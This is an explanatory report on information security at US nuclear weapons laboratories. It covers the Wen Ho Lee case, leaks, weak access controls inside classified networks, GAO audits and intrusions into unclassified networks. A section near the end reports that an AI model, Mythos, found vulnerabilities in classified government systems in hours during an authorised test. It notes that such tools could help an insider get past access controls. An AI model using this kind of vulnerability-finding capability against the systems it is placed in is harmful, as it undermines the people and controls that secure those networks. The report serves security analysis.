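A grand jury indicted Lee in December 1999 on 59 counts. According to a House member's statement in the Congressional Record (2000), 39 were for mishandling Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, ten for unlawfully obtaining defence information and ten for unlawfully keeping it. The mishandling counts could have brought a life sentence. Lee spent about nine months in solitary confinement awaiting trial.

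Lee said he had made the copies as a backup. Taipei Times (1999) reported that he acknowledged transferring older codes to his office computer for that reason. Reno and Freeh considered this implausible because Lee did not work directly on much of the material, and because investigators had found three classified documents in his office with the markings covered, cut off or deleted. But they acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that he had passed classified information to a foreign government. The government never charged him with espionage.

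The case weakened during 2000. The lead FBI agent admitted that he had testified incorrectly about what Lee had told the colleague whose computer Lee used. Judge James Parker also issued a ruling that would have required the government to reveal weapons information at a public trial. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count. In *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, Lee (2000) admitted only that he had used an unsecure computer in T Division to copy one archive to one tape, and had knowingly kept the tape where he was not permitted to have it.

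The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that Lee was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served, with no fine or probation, and that the government dropped the other 58 counts. In return, he agreed to answer questions under oath about the tapes for up to ten days. Parker reminded Lee that if the case continued, information the court had ordered the government to hand over could lead to the dismissal of every charge.

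Parker then apologised to Lee for the "unfair manner" of his detention and told him that the executive branch had "embarrassed our entire nation", according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*. Two weeks later, Reno and Freeh defended the detention, saying that seven of the ten classified tapes were missing. Lee swore that he had destroyed them and had given nobody access. He had first disclosed just before the plea that he had copied some of them. The government had interviewed more than 1,000 witnesses without learning this. Once the files were on portable tapes, it had no technical means of finding out how many copies existed.

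### What changed after 1999

In April 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson halted classified computing at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The three laboratories drew up a joint action plan to tighten their computer security, and staff took security training before normal work resumed. President Clinton had already asked the Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to review the weapons laboratories. The board reported in June.

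The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Findings* (1999) praised the Energy Department's science but condemned its security. The panel had no mandate to determine whether anyone had spied. Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* (1999) reported that the panel called the laboratories' networks "riddled with vulnerabilities" and accused middle managers of continuing "business as usual". The panel also called for a more independent agency to oversee nuclear weapons. Congress responded by creating the NNSA, which began work inside the department on 1 March 2000.

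In May 2000 staff at Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives containing nuclear secrets were missing. The loss became public in June, and the drives were found the same month. The panel's chairman, quoted in Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), said that the department had done little about the panel's recommendations. The tighter rules also drew criticism. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Security at Risk*, the head of a commission that the energy secretary set up that autumn called the department's response harsh and warned that it endangered the vitality of the laboratories' science.

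Los Alamos began separating its networks before it discovered what Lee had done, though people sometimes treat his case as the reason. In 1995, four years before the discovery, the laboratory split the shared archive into an open system and a secure one on separate networks. By 2011 it described Red as physically disconnected from its other networks. The Lee case probably sped up the change.

The split made it harder to move files between the partitions, but it did not stop Lee from making a last tape in 1997. He copied six more classified files, some of which contained the most recent data on nuclear testing. By then Los Alamos let users attach tape drives directly to secure computers, so he copied the files straight from the classified side without needing Machine C, a false label or a colleague's office.

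The table compares what different measures would probably have done about his two methods.

| Measure | Transfers in 1993–94 | Tape made in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Halting classified computing | Stopped only while the halt lasted | Stopped only while the halt lasted |
| Approval by a second person | Stopped, if that person checked the file names | Not stopped, unless the rule also covered tapes |
| Separate networks with no software route between them | Stopped, since X Division staff had no tape drives | Not stopped |
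| No personal drives on classified machines | Not stopped; the drive was on the open side | Stopped |
| Routine checks of the transfer logs | Discovered early | Possibly discovered; the FBI needed much more work to reconstruct it |

The first measure gave the laboratories time to make changes, but it could not be permanent because weapons work depends on classified computers. None of the other four would have been enough alone. Separate networks and control of drives are the strongest pair, because together they close both routes without relying on the user's honesty. A third measure is still necessary because the laboratory has to keep some drives for legitimate transfers, and somebody has to operate them.

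### The 2007 e-mails

The second case involved the leaders of Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Security (LANS) had managed the whole laboratory since 2006, despite its name and although *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data* (Vaas, 2007) calls it the "security contractor".

On 19 January 2007 a message about the materials in US nuclear weapons went to members of the company's board over unprotected networks. Time's *Anger Over Nuclear Secrets Leak* says that the government classed the incident as IMI-1, its most serious category of security breach. The category also covers suspected terrorist acts and break-ins to computers holding Top Secret information, according to a definition that POGO's *Another Security Breach at Los Alamos* quotes. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a campaign group that has long criticised the laboratories' security.

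The public learned of it five months later, when two Democratic congressmen, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, wrote to Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman. Most of what is known comes from press reports of their letter, which disagree on some details. UPI's *Security breach at Los Alamos* (2007) describes several officials sharing the information by e-mail, whereas POGO's list attributes the breach to one board member. Fox News' *Lawmakers say Los Alamos contractors officials breached security* describes the data as top secret, but the other reports describe it only as classified or highly classified. Los Alamos declined to comment, so the exact classification level and the number of senders remain uncertain.

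A team from Livermore went to recover laptops used to send the messages, and NNSA collected the board members' computers and wiped the classified information from them. The government also began a classified assessment of the damage.

Congress was investigating Los Alamos at the time, partly because police had found classified files from the laboratory on portable drives in a worker's home in 2006. *Continuing Security Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007) is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of hearings on 30 January and 20 April. The first hearing took place eleven days after the e-mails. Dingell and Stupak complained that NNSA and laboratory officials had testified without mentioning them. *Time* reported that LANS might face a financial penalty, but NNSA does not appear to have announced a fine or an order over this incident.

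### Information that never passes through a control

Lee had to get past technical or physical obstacles to move his files off a classified computer. No published account of the 2007 incident suggests that anyone copied a file from a classified machine. The sender probably typed the information into an ordinary message, from memory or notes. If so, the classified network was not involved, and a perfect air gap, a one-way link and a classifier reading every outgoing tape would not have prevented the leak.

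The two rules of the Bell-LaPadula model cannot cover this case either, because they restrict programs, not human memory. When the materials scientist logs in to her office computer after a morning on the classified one, she still remembers what she saw. The model depends on cleared people keeping such facts out of the files they write at the lower level. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia depend on this too whenever a cleared employee sends an e-mail.

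A laboratory could scan outgoing mail, and scanners are good at finding documents with classification markings, but a sentence someone has just typed has none. A scanner could look for particular words, but "plutonium" must appear in thousands of harmless messages at a weapons laboratory. Searching for a particular secret, such as which metal goes into which component, would require a list of those combinations on the mail server. That list would be classified, so an unclassified server could not hold it.

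People could review only a small share of the messages. Suppose that 10,000 employees each send 20 e-mails a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Reading one day's mail would take over 400 reviewers a full working day. Laboratories therefore rely on employees to recognise when a subject might be classified and ask a classifier before they write about it. Training helps, but it is least effective with people who discuss sensitive subjects only occasionally and might not realise that a familiar fact is classified.

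A board member who lives in another state may have only a laptop and a telephone, while the classified terminals are in guarded buildings. Sandia, for example, does not let its staff reach its classified network from home. If a company's directors need to discuss weapons materials, the laboratory can arrange for them to meet in person or use a secure facility near where they live. Otherwise they are likely to use the laptop or telephone. The laboratory can also ask whether every director needs the details, since limiting who receives them reduces the number of people who could e-mail them.

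Separate networks and controlled drives can protect a large collection, such as a set of weapons codes, even if they cannot stop anyone from revealing a single fact. A typed leak is limited by how much a person can remember and type. The record of a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in September 2000 puts Lee's copying at hundreds of megabytes. Someone typing 300 characters a minute without a mistake would need more than eight years of full-time work to enter 300 megabytes. Model weights resemble Lee's files in this respect, because nobody could memorise and retype billions of numbers. A short description of how a company trained its model is more like the e-mail, because a person could remember it and type it out.

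A single fact can still do serious damage, and an e-mail is difficult to take back. Copies remain with each recipient, on the sender's computer, on the mail servers in between and in any backups made before somebody noticed. NNSA could collect and wipe the laptops because it knew whose they were. If one of the directors had forwarded the message to a personal account, investigators would also have had to find the company that ran the account and persuade it to search its backups.

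## Limits on cleared users inside a classified zone

In 2009 GAO counted about 3,800 users on the classified network at Los Alamos. The materials scientist would need only her own project's files and perhaps a shared library of material properties, a very small part of what the network holds. If she could open everything her clearance covered, a dishonest colleague with the same clearance or an intruder using her account could collect the whole laboratory's work. An air gap would not prevent this, though it would make the files harder to take out. Wen Ho Lee took files out in 1997 using a tape drive.

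The laboratories therefore need further controls inside the classified tier. Some limit what a user can open, and others make it harder to remove what she has opened.

### Need to know on a computer

When a program opens a file, nobody is there to ask why its user needs it, so people have to decide in advance who needs what, and the computer applies their decision. The usual tool is an access group. For the scientist's project it would typically work like this:

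1. The project leader lists the people whose work requires the files.
2. An administrator creates a group containing those people and sets the project's folders so that only its members can open them.
3. When a program tries to open one of the files, the operating system checks whether the person running it belongs to the group. If not, it refuses, whatever clearance the person holds.

A chemist outside the project's group would get an error message if he tried to open its files. But the group controls only who may open the files, not for what purpose. A scientist in the group could open every file in the project the week before she resigned, and the computer would treat it as ordinary work. Groups also tend to grow, because a person who should have been added complains the same day, but nobody complains when an administrator forgets to remove someone who has changed projects.

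A group also can't limit access more narrowly than the manager's approvals do. *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, by the Energy Department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, summarised a 2001 GAO review that covered Los Alamos and Sandia. Both laboratories controlled access to the vaults and computers with their most sensitive information, but the department had been vague about how managers should document a need to know. Some managers justified each person's access in detail, while others gave hundreds of staff long-term approval for everything in a vault or computer system. Suppose 400 people are split evenly across 20 projects. A stolen account would expose one project's files if each project had its own group, but all 20 projects' files under a blanket approval.

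Access groups rarely restrict administrators, who have to repair systems and make backups. GAO found 176 people with privileged accounts on five of the network's systems. These people may include security officers and line managers as well as administrators.

**Sigma categories.** The numbered Sigma categories add need-to-know limits to Restricted Data about the design, manufacture and effects of nuclear weapons. A scientist with a Q clearance still needs separate approval for the categories her work involves. In 2009 the Los Alamos network could hold Secret Restricted Data in Sigmas 1 to 13, 15 and 20, but not Top Secret or Sigma 14 data. Sigma 14 concerns ways someone might set off a weapon without authority, so the laboratory kept it off a network with thousands of users, however good the permissions were.

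The categories resemble the need-to-know sets in the Bell-LaPadula model, but a computer can enforce them that way only if each file has a label. In 2009 Los Alamos did not mark any document on the network with its classification level. It protected everything there as Secret Restricted Data, which kept out people without the right clearance but did not keep cleared users out of each other's files. Need-to-know limits probably depended on people putting files in the right folders.

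### Disks, ports and vaults

When a scientist works on a classified file, an ordinary computer may leave a copy on its disk, and somebody can remove the disk. A diskless workstation loads its software and files from a central server each time it starts and keeps nothing once it is switched off, so a thief who took the whole machine would get no weapons data.

According to GAO, every high-profile security incident at Los Alamos had involved removable classified media, such as portable disks and drives. In July 2004, after staff reported two classified disks missing and a laser accident partly blinded a student, the laboratory's director suspended all but critical work. Los Alamos put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and NNSA gave an upper bound of $370 million. GAO accepted neither figure as accurate because the laboratory had not tracked the time people spent on the shutdown. The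 Energy Department also halted work with removable classified media at its other sites, and most of them resumed it within six weeks.

Los Alamos responded by moving information off portable media and onto its classified network, which it extended across the site with diskless machines. This left fewer disks to lose, but it put more information in one place, so network permissions mattered more.

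A diskless workstation may still have USB ports for its keyboard and mouse, and those ports also accept flash drives. Staff can disable the spare ports in software, lock the machine in a cabinet, or cover the ports with tamper-evident tape. Tape is the weakest of these measures because it does not stop anyone and reveals a breach only if somebody inspects it.

The laboratory also keeps classified material in vault-type rooms, which are secure enough that staff need not lock up each item separately. It had 139 in 2006. One contained a library of classified media, a large store of documents and several racks of classified computers. Central storage lets a custodian record who borrows each item, but the security of the computers there depended on the people allowed into the room. After a security incident in 2002, Los Alamos bought racks with locks, but it later decided that staff need not lock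 racks inside vaults.

### The 2006 flash drive

On 17 October 2006 police searched the home of a woman who had worked for one of the laboratory's subcontractors. AP's *Security has major flaws* called the search a drug bust. They found several hundred pages with classified markings and a flash drive with images of classified documents.

Her job had been to scan classified documents and index them for an electronic archive that weapons researchers could search. The project ran from September 2005 to August 2006, and she did most of the scanning, in the vault-type room with the racks. An access group could not have kept the documents from her, because she had to see them to do the work, but the lab failed to limit what else she could reach.

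- Nobody had disabled the USB and FireWire ports on the classified computers in the racks, and workers routinely opened the unlocked racks to reset machines.
- She could use a high-speed printer on the classified network, although her job did not require printing. The practice was to give every user access to it.
- An unclassified computer in the same room had working ports and a connection to the yellow network and the internet. Someone could have moved files from a classified machine to this one on a flash drive.

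Friedman concluded that locked racks would most likely have prevented her from taking the electronic files. They would not have stopped her from taking the paper, which required a limit on printing. With that limit, she might still have hidden an original document in her bag, but a custodian could notice an original missing from the shelf, which isn't possible with a printed copy.

The department had known about the ports for years. After the Lee case, the energy secretary ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified information to unclassified systems, and the order mentioned ports. The department never wrote this requirement into its general policy. In the spring of 2006, members of a Los Alamos discussion group on diskless computers were still complaining that they had no common solution. One pointed out how easily someone could copy data to a storage device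 through an open port. They sent copies of the messages to NNSA's local office about six months before the police search.

Several people might have noticed the problem in that room. The security officer responsible for its network had about 150 users spread over 22 square miles, delegated almost all the work to alternates, rarely visited and did not know that the scanning project existed. The subcontractor had brought in three of its own scanners without federal approval, and a security test in June 2006 missed them. NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half full-time reviewers for such systems, and they checked plans on paper without visiting the rooms.

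Friedman regarded the worker's own violations as the root cause. She had received security training and appeared to have disregarded it deliberately. Blaming her is fair, but a laboratory with thousands of cleared people has to expect that a few will break the rules, which is why there are controls inside the zone.

Los Alamos reported that it had secured virtually all the vulnerable USB ports, collected its flash drives and ordered staff to lock every rack of classified computers, regardless of location. Friedman's team did not have time to verify this. In July 2007 the energy secretary ordered the laboratory's new contractor to complete 14 actions by December 2008, with possible fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day. NNSA's local office confirmed in January 2009 that the contractor had completed them on time. The department also fined both the new contractor and the University of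 California, which had run the laboratory when the scanning began. By September 2008, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, Los Alamos had more than two dozen initiatives under way to physically protect its classified assets.

### A second person, and a record

A two-person rule requires two qualified people for a sensitive action, so a thief needs an accomplice. Livermore once applied such a rule to every tape going into its classified network. None of the three laboratories appears to have published a general two-person rule for people using classified computers.

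A second person in the room is useful only if they know what the first is supposed to be doing and have to watch or approve it. The scanning clerk's co-workers said the room was too noisy for them to hear the printer, and Friedman thought they might also have grown used to seeing her around the racks. Requiring such a person doubles the labour, so it makes more sense for rare actions, such as opening a rack or enabling a port, than for a year of scanning.

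A cheaper measure is to divide duties, so that the person who runs a system is not also the one who checks it. At Los Alamos the same person often did both. Friedman's team asked the laboratory's organisations how common this was, and about 80 per cent replied. Of the individuals they identified, 62 per cent could have been supervising their own work. One official told the team that the rules did not require separating the two jobs and that there was no money to do so. Friedman replied that NNSA's current guidance did require it.

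Logs record what users do, but someone has to review them. After the police search, technicians confirmed from the laboratory's computers that the clerk had been connected to the printer. Earlier checks might have led someone to ask why a clerk employed to scan documents was printing them.

Few people could read such logs in full. If each of 3,800 users opens 100 files a day, the network generates 380,000 records daily. Software has to pick out the unusual ones, which requires information about the files and people's jobs. For example, a clerk who opens 500 documents in a day may just be indexing them.

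### GAO's 2009 review of the classified network

GAO tested how well the changes had worked. Its 2008 audit had covered the laboratory's unclassified network, and between November 2008 and July 2009 its auditors examined the classified one. They chose five systems that were critical to the weapons work and ran their own tests for vulnerabilities. They also read the systems' security plans, checked training records and interviewed officials. GAO put its specific examples in a separate classified report, so the public version gives only the types of weakness:

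- **Identifying users.** Los Alamos had one-time codes for logging in but did not always use them, and it managed some passwords insecurely. A malicious insider might guess a colleague's password.
- **Limiting access.** Some users could reach more than their duties required, and some systems ran services that nobody needed.
- **Encryption.** The laboratory encrypted data on the network and its servers, but not always as NNSA required.
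- **Monitoring.** The logs recorded successful and failed logins but missed other events.
- **Software.** Staff had not dealt effectively with certain vulnerabilities.

The lack of labels made the monitoring problem worse. Los Alamos had no inventory of the classified documents on its network, so it did not know how many it had or what kinds they were. An investigator might learn that someone had logged in on a particular night but not which documents that person had opened.

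Los Alamos had tested its own systems and found 104 weaknesses in the five that GAO examined, but had not yet planned how to correct them. GAO's tests found many more. Part of the reason was that each division looked after its own computers on the classified network, and the central security office had no authority to make the divisions follow the rules. GAO acknowledged that the laboratory had isolated the network from outside access, but warned that a knowledgeable insider could exploit the weaknesses.

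**What the network cost.** Los Alamos spent about $433 million on the network in fiscal years 2001 to 2008, in 2009 dollars.

| Purpose | 2001–2008 | Share | 2008 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | $322 million | 74% | $66.3 million |
| Extending the network, including diskless machines | $48 million | 11% | $6.7 million |
| Core security programme | $45 million | 10% | $4.5 million |
| Special projects | $19 million | 4% | $2.8 million |

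Core security spending fell from $10.3 million in 2002 to $4.5 million in 2008, while total spending on the network rose from $64 million to $80 million. This trend is more worrying than security's small share of spending, which is not very informative because a single supercomputer, Roadrunner, cost about $98 million. The spending figures omit some security management, which the laboratory could not divide between its classified and unclassified networks.

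Los Alamos said it had too little money for an effective security programme. It had asked for $27 million for all its networks in 2008 and received $18 million. The directors of the three laboratories had warned NNSA about cuts in September 2006, three weeks before the police search. NNSA's chief information officer replied that the agency had allocated its available funds according to risk. The evidence favours the laboratory, at least about the method, because the department's own oversight office had reported in 2007 that NNSA had no formal process for allocating the money by risk.

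Laboratory officials told GAO that their work on the energy secretary's order had given them a solid foundation. NNSA generally agreed with GAO's findings but said that Los Alamos had improved and that officials had already identified many of the weaknesses. GAO would not credit improvements it had not tested. At NNSA's request, GAO added a recommendation that NNSA reassess the improvements 12 months after the laboratory had carried out the order, to see whether they were lasting. GAO doubted they would last, because the threat of fines had ended with the order.

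### Findings since 2009

GAO has since recorded all 14 of its public recommendations as implemented. It did not confirm until fiscal year 2014, about five years after the review, that Los Alamos had policies for marking and inventorying files on the network. GAO's published notes describe checks on policies, plans and training, but do not mention new intrusion tests. The notes are good evidence that the laboratory built the programme GAO had asked for, but weaker evidence that insiders no longer had too much access.

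Neither GAO nor the inspector general appears to have published a comparable review of the classified networks at Livermore or Sandia. A later inspector general inquiry at Los Alamos concerned how documents were labeled. Fox News' *Report finds Los Alamos lab officials failed to manage protection* described at least six incidents in which the laboratory had misclassified documents, and said that officials had not investigated alleged violations by its classification officer. If a classifier mislabels a file, software that enforces labels can let the wrong people read it.

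### An AI model and classified systems, 2026

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos, an AI model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and the claim spread. Warner said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's computer warfare organisation. Mythos's developer, Anthropic, offers the model only to selected organisations because it is good at finding flaws in software.

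AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gave a more limited account on 23 June. An unnamed US official said Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies to test Mythos on highly sensitive government systems through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding flaws in critical software. The official said the model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Anthropic and the NSA declined to comment.

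The two accounts differ on the most important point, the distinction between finding a weakness in a system and getting into it. Both are also indirect, since Warner's remark is second-hand and AP's source is anonymous. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* noted that the NSA had issued no statement, and described the exercise as an authorised test on government networks, not an attack from outside. AP's version is safer to rely on because the official distinguished between finding a weakness and getting in, and Warner's sentence does not.

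None of these accounts names Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, or identifies the systems tested, so they are not evidence that the model found anything in a weapons laboratory's network. They also do not describe the access the model had at the start. If a system had no internet connection, somebody must have placed the model inside the network or given it a copy of the software to examine, and the exercise would have tested the controls inside the boundary.

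GAO's auditors had also found weaknesses in a classified network, in a review that took about eight months. If AP's source is right, a tool can now find at least some such weaknesses in hours. An intruder who got such a tool into a classified zone, or an insider allowed to use one there, might need much less skill than before to get past the access groups. Defenders can use the same tools, but they then have more flaws to fix. Later in 2026 an internal NSA system for sharing classified information went down temporarily during maintenance. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* quoted the director, Jay Clayton, as ruling out an attack and saying that such outages happen when agencies patch their systems.

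## Intrusions into the unclassified networks

Outsiders cannot walk into a vault as the scanning clerk did, so they attack the networks connected to the internet. Intruders have broken into unclassified networks at Los Alamos and Sandia and into systems belonging to NNSA. No publicly known intrusion at the three laboratories crossed from an unclassified zone into a classified one. How reassuring that is depends on what the intruders could take from the unclassified zones and on whether the laboratories would have noticed a crossing.

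### Why the protected tier is exposed

A materials scientist uses the same desktop computer to maintain export-controlled code, order tantalum, answer journal editors and book flights. Her laboratory could disconnect it from the internet, but she would then need another computer for most of her working day. The protected network therefore holds sensitive files and also receives email from strangers.

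Los Alamos's Yellow network had over 25,000 devices, not counting servers and printers, and more than 13,000 users when GAO audited it in 2008. The classified network had about 3,800 users a year later. Yellow received about 2 million e-mails a month, plus at least 50,000 pieces of spam a day. It held export-controlled files, companies' proprietary information, confidential information from foreign governments, data on naval reactors, and the Social Security numbers and biometric records of staff and visitors.

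Officials often convey the danger by counting attacks, but the counts are hard to interpret. Los Alamos told GAO that its defences deflected more than 10 million probes a month in 2007. *U.S. labs under cyberattack* (Waterman, 2007) reports that the laboratory's spokesman, Kevin Roark, put the figure at 50,000 attempts on a typical day, or about 1.5 million a month. *DOE officials detail security concerns at labs* (Physics Today, 2008) reports that Stanley Borgia, the Energy Department's head of counterintelligence, put the total across the department at more than 400 million a month. These totals probably consist mostly of automated scans, which a firewall blocks easily. The known intrusions involved far fewer attempts, which were made much more carefully.

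### Titan Rain at Sandia

Shawn Carpenter was an analyst at Sandia who looked for intruders on its networks. Time reported in 2005 that he helped investigate a September 2003 break-in at Lockheed Martin, which then ran Sandia, and that a very similar attack hit Sandia several months later. He suspected a larger campaign only after he exchanged information with someone who did similar work for the Army. Federal investigators called the group behind the campaign Titan Rain.

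Carpenter followed the intruders back through the computers they used, mostly at night and in his own time. Time's *The Invasion of the Chinese Cyberspies* dates his first discoveries about the group to March 2004. He took his findings to contacts in Army intelligence, but federal rules bar military intelligence officers from working with US civilians, and by October the Army had passed him on to the FBI.

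He traced the group to three routers in the Chinese province of Guangdong. He planted code in the main one that e-mailed him whenever it made a connection, and within two weeks he had almost 23,000 messages. He estimated that each router served six to ten workstations, staffed around the clock. Time reported that the group stored stolen files on hijacked servers in other countries, including South Korea.

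This is good evidence of an organised operation that ran through Guangdong, but it doesn't identify who directed it. Most of the evidence comes from Carpenter, who was suing Sandia when he gave his account, though the FBI acknowledged working with him.

Public accounts give less detail about Sandia's own losses, and do not name the zone the intruders entered or list the files they took. Schneier's *Interview with Sandia Whistleblower* quotes Carpenter as saying that he had used similar methods in earlier cases to recover stolen Sandia password files. Such a file usually holds scrambled passwords, and a thief can test millions of guesses against it on his own computer without triggering any alarm at the laboratory. The military documents that Carpenter found abroad could have come from any of the group's victims.

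Sandia fired Carpenter in January 2005 for insubordination and for using its information outside the laboratory, and he lost his Q clearance. He said his supervisors had refused to let him pass his findings to federal officials. Sandia also alleged that his "backhacking" (entering the intruders' computers in return) was illegal. But Carpenter gave Time a March 2004 Sandia memo that told his team to think like "World Class Hackers" and to retrieve the tools that attackers had used.

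A New Mexico jury sided with him on 13 February 2007 and awarded him $4.3 million in punitive damages and $350,000 for psychological stress, according to FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007). Sandia said it was considering an appeal. The jurors had to decide whether Sandia wrongfully fired him, so their verdict does not establish who the intruders were or what they stole.

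Sandia's position had some justification, since an employee who breaks into a foreign computer may commit a crime, alert the people he is watching and embarrass his government. But a laboratory that keeps such findings to itself makes it harder to discover that several victims have the same intruder. According to court records cited by FCW, Sandia's employee detected attacks on the laboratory from 2002, two years before he connected any of them with those on the Army.

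### The 2007 intrusion at Los Alamos

In the autumn of 2007, attackers sent carefully written e-mails to staff at several national laboratories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which does not design weapons, published the most about the attack. Its staff received seven different messages, including one that looked like a scientific conference announcement. About 11 people opened the attachments, which gave the attackers access from 29 October. The attackers may have taken a database with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of people who visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004.

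Los Alamos told its employees on 9 November about a break-in. Roark, a laboratory spokesman, told Nextgov (*National labs suffer cybersecurity breaches*, 2007) that intruders had entered the Yellow network and removed "a significant amount of data". He would not describe the data, saying that would damage the investigation. He also declined to say whether the break-in was connected with Oak Ridge's. The laboratory has not published how it found the intrusion or how the intruders got in.

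ABC News' *Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs* (2007) quotes Livermore's spokesman as saying that the laboratory received about 1,000 e-mails with attachments in October and November, and that its security systems stopped them without any loss of data.

Roark said the intruders had compromised "a very small number, single figures" of computers at Los Alamos. Nine computers would be less than 0.04 per cent of the devices on Yellow, which seems hard to square with a significant loss of data. It is easier to understand from the way such an intrusion usually develops:

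1. An employee opens an attachment, which installs a hidden program on her computer.
2. The program runs with her permissions, so it can open her mail and every shared folder that she can open.
3. It records what she types. A stolen one-time code is soon useless, but an ordinary password keeps working until she changes it.
4. It sends the files out over the web, where the traffic resembles ordinary browsing.

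One computer can therefore expose the files of a whole project, even though they sit on a server that the intruder never broke into.

Officials at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security told ABC News they believed the attacks had originated in China, but could not tell whether a government or private group was responsible. *China Link Suspected in Lab Hacking* (Markoff, 2007) reported on a confidential Homeland Security memorandum that listed internet addresses linked to locations in China. Waterman explained that this is weak evidence because China had one of the highest proportions of infected personal computers in the world, and an attacker anywhere could have used them as a relay.

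### GAO's review of the Yellow network

GAO audited the network from May 2007 to September 2008, so the intrusion happened during the audit. GAO found that Los Alamos had a system capable of detecting intrusions and an effective staff training programme, but also weaknesses that would have helped an intruder already inside the network.

- **Passwords.** Users needed a one-time code to get onto the network. Once on it, they could create a simple password that gave another way into their e-mail and shared files. Staff also shared default passwords for some network equipment.
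- **Encryption.** The laboratory managed some internal firewalls and switches over unencrypted connections. Someone who captured an administrator's password in this way might have been able to change the rules that kept parts of the network apart.
- **Scanning.** The laboratory searched often for known flaws but left out databases and other sensitive applications.
- **Updates and attachments.** Staff had not installed one critical update to an operating system, and the mail system accepted types of attachment that can carry malicious software.

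Buildings with network equipment had signs, visible from the street, that indicated what was inside.

Los Alamos also did not know exactly how many systems it had to protect. Its security plan gave a range of 25,000 to 35,000 for the unclassified network, so there might have been 10,000 machines that nobody could confirm were up to date. The laboratory was slow to correct known problems. After Energy Department inspectors reported eight weaknesses in December 2006, it set 63 milestones for fixing them, and 26 were overdue by August 2007. A month later it listed only 11 as overdue, but staff had not yet supplied evidence that the others were complete.

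The 688 foreign nationals with access to the network came from 64 countries. Of these people, 301 were from countries that the department called sensitive, and about half of the 301 were Chinese. A significant number of people from sensitive countries could also connect remotely.

Officials disagreed about whether foreign nationals should have access to the network. The laboratory's former security chief called any such access a "bad idea", and an NNSA security official wanted foreign nationals in a tightly controlled environment, with rare exceptions. Laboratory officials replied that foreign staff could not do their jobs without access and that some had skills that were hard to find in the United States. Foreign postdoctoral researchers were also a large part of the group from which Los Alamos recruited its permanent scientists.

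The 688 foreign nationals were about 5 per cent of the network's users. Public accounts of the 2007 intrusion do not connect any of them with it, and an outsider could have used a convincing e-mail to get into an American's account just as easily. The stronger argument for restricting their access is that export-control law bars some of them from seeing some of the files, whatever their intentions. Los Alamos had installed ten more firewalls to divide the network, but department inspectors said these could not control foreign nationals "scattered across" it.

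Los Alamos spent about $51.4 million on protecting the Yellow network in fiscal years 2001 to 2007, and $87.7 million on protecting and maintaining the classified network. Annual spending on Yellow rose from $2.3 million to a peak of $11.5 million in 2005, then fell to $9.1 million in 2007. For 2008 the laboratory received $7.7 million, about $1 million less than it wanted.

Officials at the laboratory said the shortage might leave users untrained and disks of sensitive data improperly erased. NNSA said the officials had never properly justified the request. GAO faulted both sides because neither had a satisfactory way of linking spending to risk. Many of the weaknesses it found, such as shared default passwords, would have cost little to fix, so more money alone would probably not have eliminated them.

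GAO made 11 public recommendations and another 41 in a restricted report. NNSA agreed that much work remained. Two weeks after the audit's date, the laboratory's director, Michael Anastasio, told a House subcommittee that he generally agreed with the findings (*Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio*, 2008). He called Yellow the "backbone" of the laboratory's operations and cyber threats his greatest concern. He said Los Alamos was building a separate unclassified network for its foreign staff and that the controls would be fully in place in early 2009.

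He also described "glove box computing", named after the sealed boxes in which technicians handle plutonium. The laboratory planned to cut some functions on Yellow off from the internet, starting with finance and personnel. That would have protected records like those Oak Ridge lost, without moving everything onto classified machines.

The separate network evidently did not take in all the foreign staff, since some could still use Yellow in 2011.

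### SolarWinds and SharePoint

The next two cases began with software that thousands of organisations used. In 2020 intruders altered updates to Orion, SolarWinds's program for monitoring networks. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, and installing them gave the intruders access to customers' networks. The security company FireEye discovered the intrusion that December while investigating a breach of its own network. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

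Politico reported on 17 December 2020 that officials had found suspicious activity on networks at Los Alamos, Sandia and the NNSA office that transports nuclear weapons and materials. The Energy Department said the malicious software had reached only business networks and had not affected its essential national security functions, including those of NNSA. It did not publish what, if anything, the intruders took from the laboratories. The altered software update gave the intruders a way into the organisations that installed it, but they used it at only a small share of them.

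In July 2025 attackers used previously unknown flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The flaws affected servers that customers ran themselves but not Microsoft's own cloud service. The Energy Department said the attacks began affecting it, including NNSA, on 18 July. It said a very small number of systems were affected, partly because it used the cloud widely. Bloomberg reported the breach at NNSA and cited a person who knew of no sensitive or classified information being taken. The early accounts do not appear to name any of the three laboratories.

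The SharePoint case supports NNSA's move to shared cloud services to some extent, because one supplier could protect all its cloud customers at once. But the SolarWinds case shows the risk of relying on one supplier, since one altered update reached thousands of its customers. No intrusion into the networks of Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia in 2026 appears to have become public.

### What many harmless files reveal together

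A spy who took the materials scientist's unclassified files would not get her warhead calculation, but he might get an order for tantalum plates of a particular thickness, a calendar showing four meetings with the same engineer at Sandia, a travel claim for the Pantex plant and a list of people with access to her project's folder. Each is routine, but together they might show which component she works on, who else works on it and when the laboratory expects to finish.

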